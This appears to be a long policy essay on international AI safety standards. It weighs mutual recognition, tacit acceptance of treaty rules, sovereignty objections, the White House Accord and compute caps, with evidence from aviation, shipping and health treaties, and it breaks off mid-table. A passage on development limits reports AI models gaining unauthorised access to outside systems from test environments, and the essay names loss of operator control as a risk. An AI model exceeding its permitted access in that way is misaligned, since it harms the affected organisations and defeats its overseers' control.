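The main objection to starting small is that the founding members may fix the terms for everyone else. Suppose seven rich countries agree on a set of tests, a list of trusted testers and a threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. Brazil then applies to join. By then, developers have built their procedures around the seven countries' rules, and the members have little reason to change those rules. Brazil can either accept a threshold it had no part in choosing or stay out and have its developers repeat every test.

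*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives the like-minded group its lowest rating for legitimacy, yet suggests that group for setting safety thresholds because thresholds reflect its members' values and appetite for risk. But outsiders have the most to lose from thresholds. One that is too lax exposes people everywhere to risk, and one that is too strict may keep useful models from countries that would have accepted the danger. A like-minded group could begin with test methods and report formats, where values matter less, and leave thresholds to a wider group.

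Poorer countries also have a commercial worry. Wasi and colleagues warn that standards can become trade barriers when established companies shape them or tie them to their own tools, and that firms in the Global South may be unable to pay for compliance. They recommend open standards, free reference software and help with building expertise. Access to AI models could also become a bargaining tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum that would share the technology with participants that followed its rules, citing aviation safety and international financial standards as examples. A country without a frontier developer would find such an offer hard to refuse, so its consent would be weak evidence that it thought the rules were fair.

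A club may also prompt a rival club. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Two blocs that each recognised only their own tests would bring back the duplication that recognition was meant to remove and make it harder to agree a common standard later.

Supporters can reply that waiting for a fair global process would mean having no process for at least several years. The Financial Action Task Force also began as a small group, and most countries later adopted its recommendations. But most of those countries did not help write the original recommendations and adopted them under market pressure, which supports the critics.

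Trade law gives outsiders some help. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a government that recognises some countries' certificates or licences for service suppliers must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate entry. The rule was written with professionals such as accountants in mind, but access to an AI model over the internet probably counts as a service. Because the rule guarantees only a chance to negotiate, the founders of an AI club could help outsiders more by publishing their entry criteria at the start, admitting any country whose testers met them, and setting a date on which newcomers could renegotiate the rules on equal terms.

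## The case against using either device now

Both plans are based on the premise that governments should bind themselves to common AI safety standards. Opponents object on four grounds: national sovereignty, the consent of parliaments, the immaturity of AI testing, and a belief that the most dangerous development needs limits instead of standards. Some of them think the plans go too far, while others think they fall well short.

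### Sovereignty and the White House Accord

The sovereignty objection has the most powerful backer, the US administration. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". Only the "globalist" version would leave room for strong American rules.

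Either version fits the administration's earlier position. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By contrast, China's president, Xi Jinping, called in Shenzhen for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

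The argument for the American position is roughly that a treaty body would probably give the United States one vote among many, while much of the cost of its rules would fall on American companies. If those companies slowed down and Chinese ones only pretended to, America would lose its lead and the world would be no safer. An elected government can also repeal its own bad rules, but it would need other states' votes to repeal a treaty's.

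In place of international rules, the administration relies on voluntary commitments, above all the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being its name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, to which the companies attached no dates. The White House published the first dates on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

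| Layer of control | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
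| An independent committee of the board, which receives the other layers' reports | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has advantages over a treaty. Its first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while a new MARPOL rule takes at least 16 months from adoption to entry into force. The Accord also covers training, which most product rules would not.

Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could end up with six different sets, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The people closest to the Accord disagree about how much it settles. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David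 Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

The administration promotes the same approach abroad. MeriTalk noted that the New Delhi summit declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". All G20 members, including China, have since endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favours sector-specific rules over new regulatory agencies. So the United States takes part in international AI policy, although it stayed out of the autumn's declarations on safety.

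One reply is that shared safety rules can be very narrow. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists four dangers that worry governments with very different politics: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape their operators' control. For those dangers alone, it proposes a threshold, testing before release and incident reporting, and argues that this would not amount to global regulation. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Even Washington therefore accepts the case for early testing, though it still rejects making it compulsory.

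A second difficulty for the American position is that the administration will regulate across borders when it writes the rules. Business Standard reported that, days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department brought data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under American licensing to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips there. Governments in those countries might fairly ask why sovereignty protects only the United States.

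The objection also applies much more strongly to tacit acceptance than to mutual recognition. When American regulators rely on a European drug inspection, they apply American law and can stop relying on the inspection. A similar arrangement for AI tests would not give foreign bodies any power to make American rules.

### Consent by silence

A parliament controls a treaty mainly through its power to refuse ratification. Under tacit acceptance, it uses that power only once, before the country joins. Officials can later adopt a new rule abroad, the minister can let the deadline for objections pass, and legislators may first hear of the rule when the government asks them to pass a law implementing it. If they refuse, they put their country in breach of the treaty. A government could also use the procedure to get a rule adopted abroad that it could not get through its own parliament.

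An environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency for departing from decisions that the Montreal Protocol's parties had taken on a pesticide, methyl bromide. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that those decisions were not law enforceable in American courts. The judges thought that treating them as law would raise serious doubts about whether the Constitution lets the country hand lawmaking to an international body. The decisions were not formal adjustments under the protocol, so the ruling does not settle the status of every rule made this way, but rules made by an AI treaty body would raise the same doubts.

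In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer examined how international bodies come to impose obligations on states that have not individually accepted them, and why governments tolerate this. Andrew Guzman's *Against Consent* (2012) went further, arguing that international law takes consent too seriously. If each state can refuse any change to its own duties, only changes that leave every state at least as well off as before survive.

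Suppose a rule on protecting model weights would save the rest of the world $100 billion in damage and cost one country's developers $1 billion. That country can refuse, even though the gain is a hundred times the loss. Other states could in theory pay it to agree, but states seldom manage such bargains. Guzman wanted to rely less on consent, without abolishing it.

This is a good argument for majority voting, as in the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. It is a much weaker argument for SOLAS-style tacit acceptance, because the country in the example would object and stay exempt. Tacit acceptance overcomes delay and inattention but not opposition. The critics of silent consent are therefore attacking something much milder than what Guzman defended.

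The usual reply is that the state did consent, because its parliament approved the procedure when it ratified the treaty and its government can still object or withdraw. The United States used its right to object in July 2025, when it rejected the WHO's new health regulations, partly on grounds of sovereignty.

The strength of the reply depends on what the parliament approved. Legislators who accept future amendments on fire detection in ships have a fair idea of what may follow, but in ten years "AI safety" could include almost anything. Withdrawal is also a poor safeguard if the treaty ties market access to membership, as some supporters propose.

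Parliaments can protect themselves to some extent. Under Dutch law, an amendment to a treaty annex that only carries out the treaty's provisions needs no parliamentary approval, unless parliament, when approving the treaty, reserved the right to approve such changes. An AI treaty could build on this by requiring governments to send each proposed rule to their parliaments as soon as the objection period opened. That would probably require a longer objection period, which would delay the rules.

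### Too little practice to codify

Lloyd's Register was grading ships for insurers in the 1760s, so the diplomats who agreed the first SOLAS convention in 1914 could choose among methods that surveyors had used for generations. Drafters of an AI standard would have far less to choose from. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers widely regard AI evaluation as an immature science, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

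Experts do not agree on which models to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements, most of which set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One proposal starts at 10²¹ operations and another at 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on what would make AI development safe, and expects that for now their answers would conflict, with no clear majority.

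Codifying a weak test could be worse than having no test. Developers would train their models to pass it, and passing results would reassure governments. Mutual recognition would spread this mistaken confidence to other states.

Aviation history offers some support for using these devices early. The Paris Convention of 1919, signed only 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, required certificates of airworthiness for aircraft flying between member states and let a commission revise the technical annexes by a three-quarters majority. Aircraft were still mostly wood and fabric, but factories had just built tens of thousands of them for a world war, and engineers knew a lot about why they crashed. Nobody has comparable experience with serious failures of frontier AI.

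Some practice does exist. According to GCSP, South Korea's law, China's standards and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use thresholds of around 10²⁶ operations, so legislators are much closer to agreement than treaty drafters. A reporting deadline of about 72 hours also has precedents in other dangerous industries. The threshold and the deadline would be reasonable to standardise first. They settle which models deserve attention and how quickly governments learn of incidents, but leave open the harder question of when a model is safe enough to release.

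Scholefield and colleagues want to go further without waiting for the science. Their proposed treaty would have an international network of AI safety institutes audit models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold, and would let the network pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. They also describe an argument by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that reverses the burden of proof by requiring developers to produce positive evidence of safety. On that view, immature testing is a reason to hold back the model rather than the rule. But if no available test can show that a powerful model is safe, the rule becomes a ban, which some people would welcome.

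### Limits on development instead of product standards

People who fear losing control of AI think that standards for finished products come too late. A ship can do little harm before it leaves the yard, but an AI model may be able to act on the outside world while its developer is still testing it. This has happened on a small scale. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. An authority that examined models only before release would have acted too late to prevent them.

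This group looks to arms control, where rivals who distrust each other agree on a limit and then verify it. The MIRI treaty drafts belong to this tradition. Finke addresses how the limits should end, which most such proposals leave aside. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Better data and methods would still improve AI under the cap, though presumably more slowly.

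Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, including the START treaty on nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none of them sets out conditions under which the parties would declare the job done and end the treaty. For AI, Finke recommends the following:

- The cap lasts five years. During that time a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
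- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
- A party may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

The notice period is based on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider started building one. Finke would also reverse the order of the ozone treaties, setting the limits first and the detailed conditions afterwards, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

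Arms control has a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which has now expired. Finke acknowledges this weakness and assumes that, without technical means of halting each other's AI development, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

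Better training methods weaken a cap, so it would also need the regular updates that tacit acceptance is designed to allow. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil, who propose that states review their threshold at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. START, by contrast, ran for 15 years. A treaty that limited training would therefore need a quick way to change its numerical limits, but one that did not let members opt out.

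Governments could put a verified limit on the largest training runs, as in arms control, and still use ordinary product standards for everything else. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it separately publishes safety standards for reactors, which are mostly advisory. The difficulty is political, because loss of control is the risk that would justify the toughest treaty. GCSP calls it the most debated of its four dangers, so it is the one on which governments agree least.

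### Which objections could fall

Immaturity is the objection most likely to be resolved with time. Finke expects experts' views to converge as the risks become more apparent. Testing methods should also improve with use, but they may not improve faster than the models do.

The sovereignty objection depends partly on circumstances. The fear of falling behind China would fade if China accepted the same rules and others could verify that it followed them. The Accord's signatories have already agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. The objection also depends on how serious states believe the danger is. Finke observes that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they thought nuclear war might destroy them. A refusal to follow any rule written abroad would remain even if these circumstances changed, but the United States does not take that position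 in other fields. It belongs to ICAO and the IMO and accepts rules adopted through their opt-out procedures.

The consent objection is a matter of principle for anyone who thinks only legislators may create new legal duties, so better tests or a friendlier China would not answer it. Drafters can make it less pressing by keeping the annexes narrow and involving parliaments early, which may satisfy most legislators but not those who object on principle.

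The case for arms control depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Strong evidence that developers can keep powerful models under control would remove this objection, and Finke's scheme allows for that by letting the cap rise. A serious accident would strengthen the arms control objection and weaken the sovereignty objection. It might therefore make binding standards politically possible while also persuading governments that standards were not enough.

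## Uptake: do states accept the rules and carry them out?

People who argue about consent by silence assume that the procedure works, meaning that states take on new duties and carry them out. Uptake has three steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. A state joins a treaty, becomes legally bound by a rule that the members adopt later, and then applies that rule by passing a law, training inspectors and acting on what they find. Treaty depositaries count how many states have completed the first step and can work out how many have completed the second. Measuring the third requires auditors, and they find that far fewer states complete it.

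### Does the default make the difference?

Tacit acceptance relies on a guess that governments that never get round to approving a rule will probably not get round to objecting to it either. The best-known test of this guess is *Treaty Options* by the law professor Jean Galbraith (2013), which looked at reservations and at clauses that let a state vary how far a treaty commits it, and argued that the framing of such options matters "powerfully".

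Many treaties let each party decide whether the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, may hear cases about the treaty. These treaties allow an unusually clean comparison of opt-in and opt-out clauses. Under an opt-in clause, the court has no power over a party until that party declares that it accepts. Under an opt-out clause, the court has that power until the party declares that it does not accept. A state needs at most one declaration to get what it wants, so a state with a firm view should get the same result under either clause.

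Hyvarinen reports in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* that only a small percentage of states had accepted the court's jurisdiction under opt-in clauses, while 80 per cent had left it in place under opt-out clauses. The UN's climate convention has an opt-in clause, and only the Netherlands, out of close to 200 parties, had used it.

The kind of treaty may explain both the clause and the result. Diplomats who expect resistance to the court will tend to write an opt-in clause, while those negotiating with friendly states can risk an opt-out. Hyvarinen reports that the findings still point strongly to framing after accounting for other possible factors, but because the clauses were not assigned at random, the study alone cannot settle whether framing caused the result.

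Another of Galbraith's results suggests that attention matters as well as the default. Some human rights treaties put an extra commitment in an optional protocol, a separate short treaty, instead of an opt-in clause in the main text. States must actively accept either one, so the default is the same, but in most cases they join the protocols at much higher rates. A protocol has its own title, signing ceremony and list of members that campaigners can show a minister, whereas an opt-in clause sits near the end of a long text.

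Shipping provides a better test of the default, because the procedure changed while the treaty, the subject and most of the states stayed the same. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, which needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. None entered into force. Under the 1974 version, which uses tacit acceptance, amendments have routinely entered into force since 1980. This comparison favours the default as the explanation.

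It is less clear why the default works. Galbraith thinks the pattern contradicts the usual assumption that states choose rationally and fits findings from behavioural economics, such as people's tendency to favour whatever option is presented as the status quo. Another explanation is that a declaration to opt in or out takes a legal memo, the agreement of other ministries and a minister's signature, and busy officials skip that work when little depends on it. Both explanations predict the same uptake on paper. Under both, though, a state bound by its silence may be one where nobody read the rule, which is a poor start for carrying it out.

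The result may not carry over well to AI. First, accepting the court's jurisdiction has no immediate cost, and most states never face a case. A rule on testing frontier models would immediately cost identifiable companies money, and those companies have lobbyists. Second, defaults are weakest when something is at stake. The United States joined an optional protocol giving the court power over disputes about consular access, but withdrew in 2005, a year after losing a case to Mexico.

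The other reason is that governments accept silent consent far more readily for updates than for new treaties. The UN Secretariat once suggested that certain treaties might enter into force automatically for every state that neither voted against them nor opted out. States objected strongly, according to a 1985 UN review cited in Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*. States would therefore still need to ratify an AI treaty at the start.

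### Who has joined

| Treaty | Members | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | 196 parties (2024) | Whether a party can detect an outbreak |
| Chicago Convention | 193 parties (2026) | Military, customs and police aircraft |
| SOLAS | More than 167 parties, with 99 per cent of world tonnage (2025) | Warships, fishing vessels and most cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage |
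| 1958 vehicle agreement | About 60 parties (2025) | The United States, China and India; which regulations each party applies |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026) | China; national defence |

States join a treaty for what membership gives them. An airline needs its home country inside the aviation system to fly abroad, and a shipowner without valid SOLAS papers can expect trouble in port. The vehicle agreement offers less to a country that makes no cars, and fewer than a third of the world's states belong. Opt-out revision does not explain the wide membership in the first three rows, because the UN's climate convention has about as many parties and its members amend it by ratification.

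This suggests that the number of states that join an AI treaty will depend on the benefits attached to it, such as access to chips, models or markets, and hardly at all on how its annexes are revised.

### Who is bound by a new rule

Once states have joined a treaty, nearly all of them accept rules adopted through an opt-out process. The clearest figure comes from health. When the World Health Assembly shortened the deadlines for future amendments in 2022, four of the 196 parties rejected the change. About 98 per cent accepted it, most by taking no action.

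The number of parties to the vehicle agreement can be a misleading measure of uptake, because a party may lawfully apply none of its more than 160 regulations. The European Union and Japan apply a large share, and some other parties apply far fewer. The UN keeps an up-to-date list of which parties apply each regulation, which is much more useful to a headlamp exporter than the list of members. An AI treaty built this way could have sixty parties even if only ten had accepted its rule about testing for biological weapons.

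In aviation the formal position is less clear, because a state can depart from a standard as long as it notifies ICAO of the difference. ICAO has traditionally published supplements to its annexes that sort member states into those that have notified differences, those that have reported having none, and those it has not heard from. The last group is often large and includes both states that comply fully and states that do not.

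An unnotified difference is more dangerous than a notified one, because a pilot or foreign regulator who knows that a country marks its runways differently can allow for it. No one has a reliable worldwide count of unnotified differences, since a state that fails to notify one has often never compared its own rules with the annex. ICAO's annexes contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a small aviation authority may have only a handful of people to check them. A state that leaves the notice of a new standard unread may also fail to report that it does not comply, and outsiders cannot tell its silence from compliance.

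### Who applies it

ICAO does more than most treaty bodies to check whether states carry out its rules. It began voluntary audits of states in the 1990s and made them mandatory in 1999. Auditors assess each country using several hundred standard questions on its aviation law, regulator, pilot licensing, airworthiness, airports, air traffic services and accident investigation. The share of satisfactory answers is the country's score for "effective implementation".

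The worldwide average score was close to 70 per cent in the early 2020s. The best performers score above 95 per cent, while dozens of states are below 60 per cent, the target ICAO once set for weaker states to reach by 2017. Roughly three answers in ten are still unsatisfactory, even though aviation has near-universal membership, eight decades of practice and an obvious incentive to prevent crashes.

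States score higher on having an aviation law than on having enough qualified technical staff or resolving identified safety problems. A parliament can pass a law in a few days, but governments constantly struggle to keep experienced engineers because airlines pay more. AI regulators have the same problem when they try to hire people who can evaluate frontier models.

The score measures a government's oversight, not the safety of its aircraft. Audits can also be years apart, so some scores are out of date. But compliance looks no better on a more direct measure, the completion of accident reports. International standards call for a final report on a serious accident within 12 months if possible. The airlines' association IATA counted 214 accidents between 2018 and 2022, and in 2023 it could find only 96 final reports that met the requirements. Investigators of the latest accidents had had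 barely a year to finish, but that explains only some of the shortfall, not most of it.

ICAO's latest effort is to improve enforcement of the rules of the air, which govern things like right of way and flight altitudes. Under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, states promise to prosecute people who break these rules, and over the high seas no state may file a difference. In October 2026 ICAO reported that enforcement was "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*. Its Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on Article 12 since the convention was signed in 1944, and a platform through which one country can report a suspected violation to another and reach a named official who will answer. States could meet their duty through fines, civil actions or education as well as criminal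 trials.

These proposals are modest and still have to go to the ICAO Council, but they suggest that removing the opt-out does not ensure that states carry out the rules. Article 12 is among the strictest parts of aviation law on paper, yet in 2026 the committee was still working on how governments should contact each other.

CAPA also reports that ICAO's legal director, Michal Gill, said geopolitical tensions increasingly distract the organisation's governing bodies and make standards harder to write and implement.

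States can formally accept rules long before they are able to carry them out, as happened in public health. The International Health Regulations of 2005 took effect in 2007 and gave states until 2012 to build the basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, including laboratories and surveillance. By late 2014, only 64 of the 196 parties had told the WHO that they had done so. Most of the others had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied about their plans.

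States now grade themselves every year on a list of capacities, and the average score in the early 2020s was around 65 per cent. That is probably too high, because outside experts who visit countries at their invitation have tended to give lower scores than governments give themselves.

Covid-19 then overwhelmed several countries within weeks, even though they had graded themselves highly. The grades measured whether laboratories and plans existed, not whether a government would use them in time. A self-assessment of AI oversight would have the same weakness. A ministry could truthfully report that it had an AI safety institute, a testing procedure and an incident hotline, and nobody would know whether they worked until a dangerous model appeared.

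Outsiders cannot calculate a similar figure for how fully states apply SOLAS. The IMO has audited its member states since 2016, but it publishes the lessons without naming the countries. Most of the public evidence about badly run ships comes from foreign port inspectors. The secrecy may well get more honest answers from governments, but it leaves the public with only a figure for formal membership, which is 99 per cent of world tonnage.

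### The one AI treaty there is

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Ten parties, including the EU, signed on the first day, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) by Marc Rotenberg, who runs an AI policy centre in the United States and took part in drafting the treaty. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

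The number of signatories depends on how the EU is counted. Rotenberg reached 37 in January 2025 by counting the EU's 27 members individually, and the same method would now give 47. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, as have five of the 11 observer states that helped draft the text: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists one ratification as of 23 October 2026, from the EU. The convention needs five to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, there is a waiting period of at least three months. If four more parties ratified on the last day of 2026, the treaty would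 enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The opt-in route is slow even for a willing party such as the EU. The EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024, and the Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026. The process took 20 months, although the EU intends to implement the treaty through a law it already had, the AI Act.

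The convention would do little for frontier safety even if everyone ratified it. Its text (reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025) obliges parties to require testing before first use only "where appropriate". It exempts national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work on an unreleased frontier model would probably fall outside the convention.

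China cannot simply sign the treaty, either, because until it enters into force it is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped to draft it. After that, other states can join only by invitation, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.

Article 28, on amendments, is nearly the opposite of tacit acceptance. The Council's Committee of Ministers approves an amendment and sends it to the parties, and it enters into force thirty days after all of them have formally accepted it. A party that neglects to accept it can therefore delay it for everyone, whereas the ordinary rule of treaty law would let the amendment bind the states that agree to it. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, but states would have to ratify those too unless the drafters chose a quicker method.

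The Council of Europe's earlier data protection convention succeeded in getting states to join. It opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1985 and gathered 55 ratifications by Rotenberg's count. Governments adopted a protocol to modernise it in 2018, but seven years later the protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed. By then, the technology it was meant to catch up with had advanced to include chatbots.

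### Opt in or opt out: the fight over companies

The drafters of the AI convention did argue about defaults, but over whether the treaty should cover private companies rather than over amendments. Talks stalled on this question in January 2024. The United States led a group, including Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, that wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let each state opt in its private companies. The EU wanted companies covered from the start, with a right to opt out. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the American-led group threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

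The diplomats evidently thought the difference between the two positions mattered, although on a strictly rational view they were nearly the same, because every state could get what it wanted under either. A contributor to the international law blog Opinio Juris (2015), discussing Galbraith's findings and trade in services, had asked whether treaty negotiators understand how much the structure of a choice shapes what states do. These negotiators seem to have understood this well, and each side wanted the default that suited it.

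Under the final text, each party must address the risks from private companies in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare, at signature or ratification, how it will do so. It can apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures", with neither option as the default, and it can change its declaration at any time. All five states in the American-led group have since signed, so the compromise worked at the signing stage.

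It is much less certain that the treaty will lead states to cover companies. By October 2026 only three signatories had declared how they would do so. Norway will apply the chapters to companies, and the EU will cover them through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not name them. The remaining 18, including the United States and Britain, can wait until they ratify. A state that doesn't want to regulate its AI companies could copy Ukraine's wording, which allows anything from a strict licensing law to an information leaflet.

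Requiring each government to declare its position on a rule is a respectable alternative to tacit acceptance, because the government has to read the rule first. This is slower, and governments can still give vague answers.

### Consent by default, compliance on request

Opt-out adoption solves a real problem, and the six amendments to the old SOLAS convention that never entered into force show how serious it is. It gives every willing state the same text on the same date. But it cannot supply the national laws, the inspectors or the willingness to act on what they find, and the audit results suggest that most of the shortfall comes from these gaps.

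For frontier AI the shortfall might be smaller than in aviation, at least for some rules. Almost every country has an airport to oversee, but only a handful have a developer of frontier models. A rule on testing before release would need competent regulators in perhaps ten countries, and the average score of the other 180 would hardly matter. Rules on reporting incidents, securing data centres or dealing with copied model weights would need working authorities in far more places. Drafters who combine the two kinds of rule would needlessly end up with a shortfall like aviation's.

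They could also treat silence differently before and after a rule takes effect. A state that said nothing while a rule was up for adoption would count as accepting it, as now. Once the rule was in force, each state would have to submit the law that carries it out, along with any differences from the rule, by a fixed date. A state that sent nothing would appear on a public list as not applying the rule. ICAO's third group, the states it has not heard from, partly serves as such a list, but states face no consequence for being in it.

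## Holdouts: what happens when powerful states refuse?

Most governments that do badly in an aviation audit lack engineers or money, whereas a holdout could carry out the rule but chooses not to. A powerful holdout can also penalize other states for supporting the rule. The hardest recent test is a dispute over ship emissions at the IMO. Most of the governments that took a side wanted a binding rule, and they had a working tacit acceptance procedure for adopting it. Twenty months after approving a draft, they still have not adopted it.

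### A price on ships' emissions

Shipping produces around 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to cut those emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was supposed to turn that aim into law by amending MARPOL's annex on air pollution. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) presents it as the first scheme to combine compulsory emissions limits with emissions pricing across a whole industry.

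Each ship would report how much greenhouse gas it emitted per unit of energy, counting emissions from producing its fuel as well as burning it. Two limits, one stricter than the other, would tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries. According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, governments left it to later guidelines to settle how the money would be spent and who would decide. Tacit acceptance would therefore have bound governments that did not object to a fund whose spending rules did not yet exist.

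The IMO approves a draft at one meeting and adopts it at a later one. In April 2025 the committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, after Saudi Arabia called for a vote, according to UCL (2025), a readout by shipping researchers at University College London. 24 delegations abstained and the United States stayed away. Approval needs only a simple majority, but the framework won 80 per cent of the votes cast, above the two-thirds that adoption requires. If governments had held their positions until the adoption meeting in October, the framework would have passed.

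### The campaign before the October vote

The United States spent the summer trying to change those positions. In the title of an August 2025 joint statement, it promised to defeat the framework and called it a "Global Carbon Tax" (cited in Charleston School of Law's *Trump Administration Strikes IMO Strides Towards Net-Zero Emissions by 2050*). On 10 October, four days before the adoption meeting, the secretaries of state, energy and transportation listed possible measures against countries that supported the framework, including closing American ports to their ships, restricting visas for their crews, charging extra port fees and sanctioning officials.

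The opponents also made economic and legal arguments. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the United States submitted an assessment of the cost to commercial shipping, and that it joined Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Sierra Leone, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela in an analysis of the effect on inflation. BIMCO reports that several governments also thought a charge and a fund fell outside MARPOL's purpose, although the IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could include them if they chose.

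At the October meeting, a group of states proposed requiring explicit acceptance for the framework. About 108 states are party to the air pollution annex. Under tacit acceptance, opponents would need written objections from 36 of them, or from states with half of the world's tonnage, to block the framework. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would need written approval from 72 states that together hold half the tonnage to bring it into force. Many other states insisted on tacit acceptance, the usual procedure. Bureau Veritas, a French company that inspects ships, writes that the challenge to tacit acceptance "crystallised the divide amongst the delegates". The drafting group put both options in the text and left the choice to the full meeting.

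BIMCO explains why supporters could not simply agree to explicit acceptance. The draft set fixed dates, and its first monitoring year was to start on 1 January 2028, soon after the 16-month tacit acceptance period would have ended. Under explicit acceptance, nobody could say when the framework would enter into force, or whether some of its deadlines would already have passed by then.

The meeting never voted on the procedure. On the last day Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Another 21 delegations abstained. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* lists some of the changes in position since April: China and India, which had supported approval, voted to postpone, and Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

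According to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, UCL's researchers concluded that American threats of tariffs and reprisals had been effective. The threats probably did sway some governments, but they are unlikely to explain China's vote, and Greece's very large shipping industry has its own reasons to dislike the cost. We cannot tell from votes alone whether governments feared Washington or had doubts about the text.

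### Why the opponents did not wait to object

Opponents could have let the committee adopt the framework and then objected. The table shows what they would have needed to block it at each stage, assuming that the 106 delegations that voted for or against adjournment would also have voted on adoption.

| Stage | What opponents needed | Effect of a government staying neutral |
|---|---|---|
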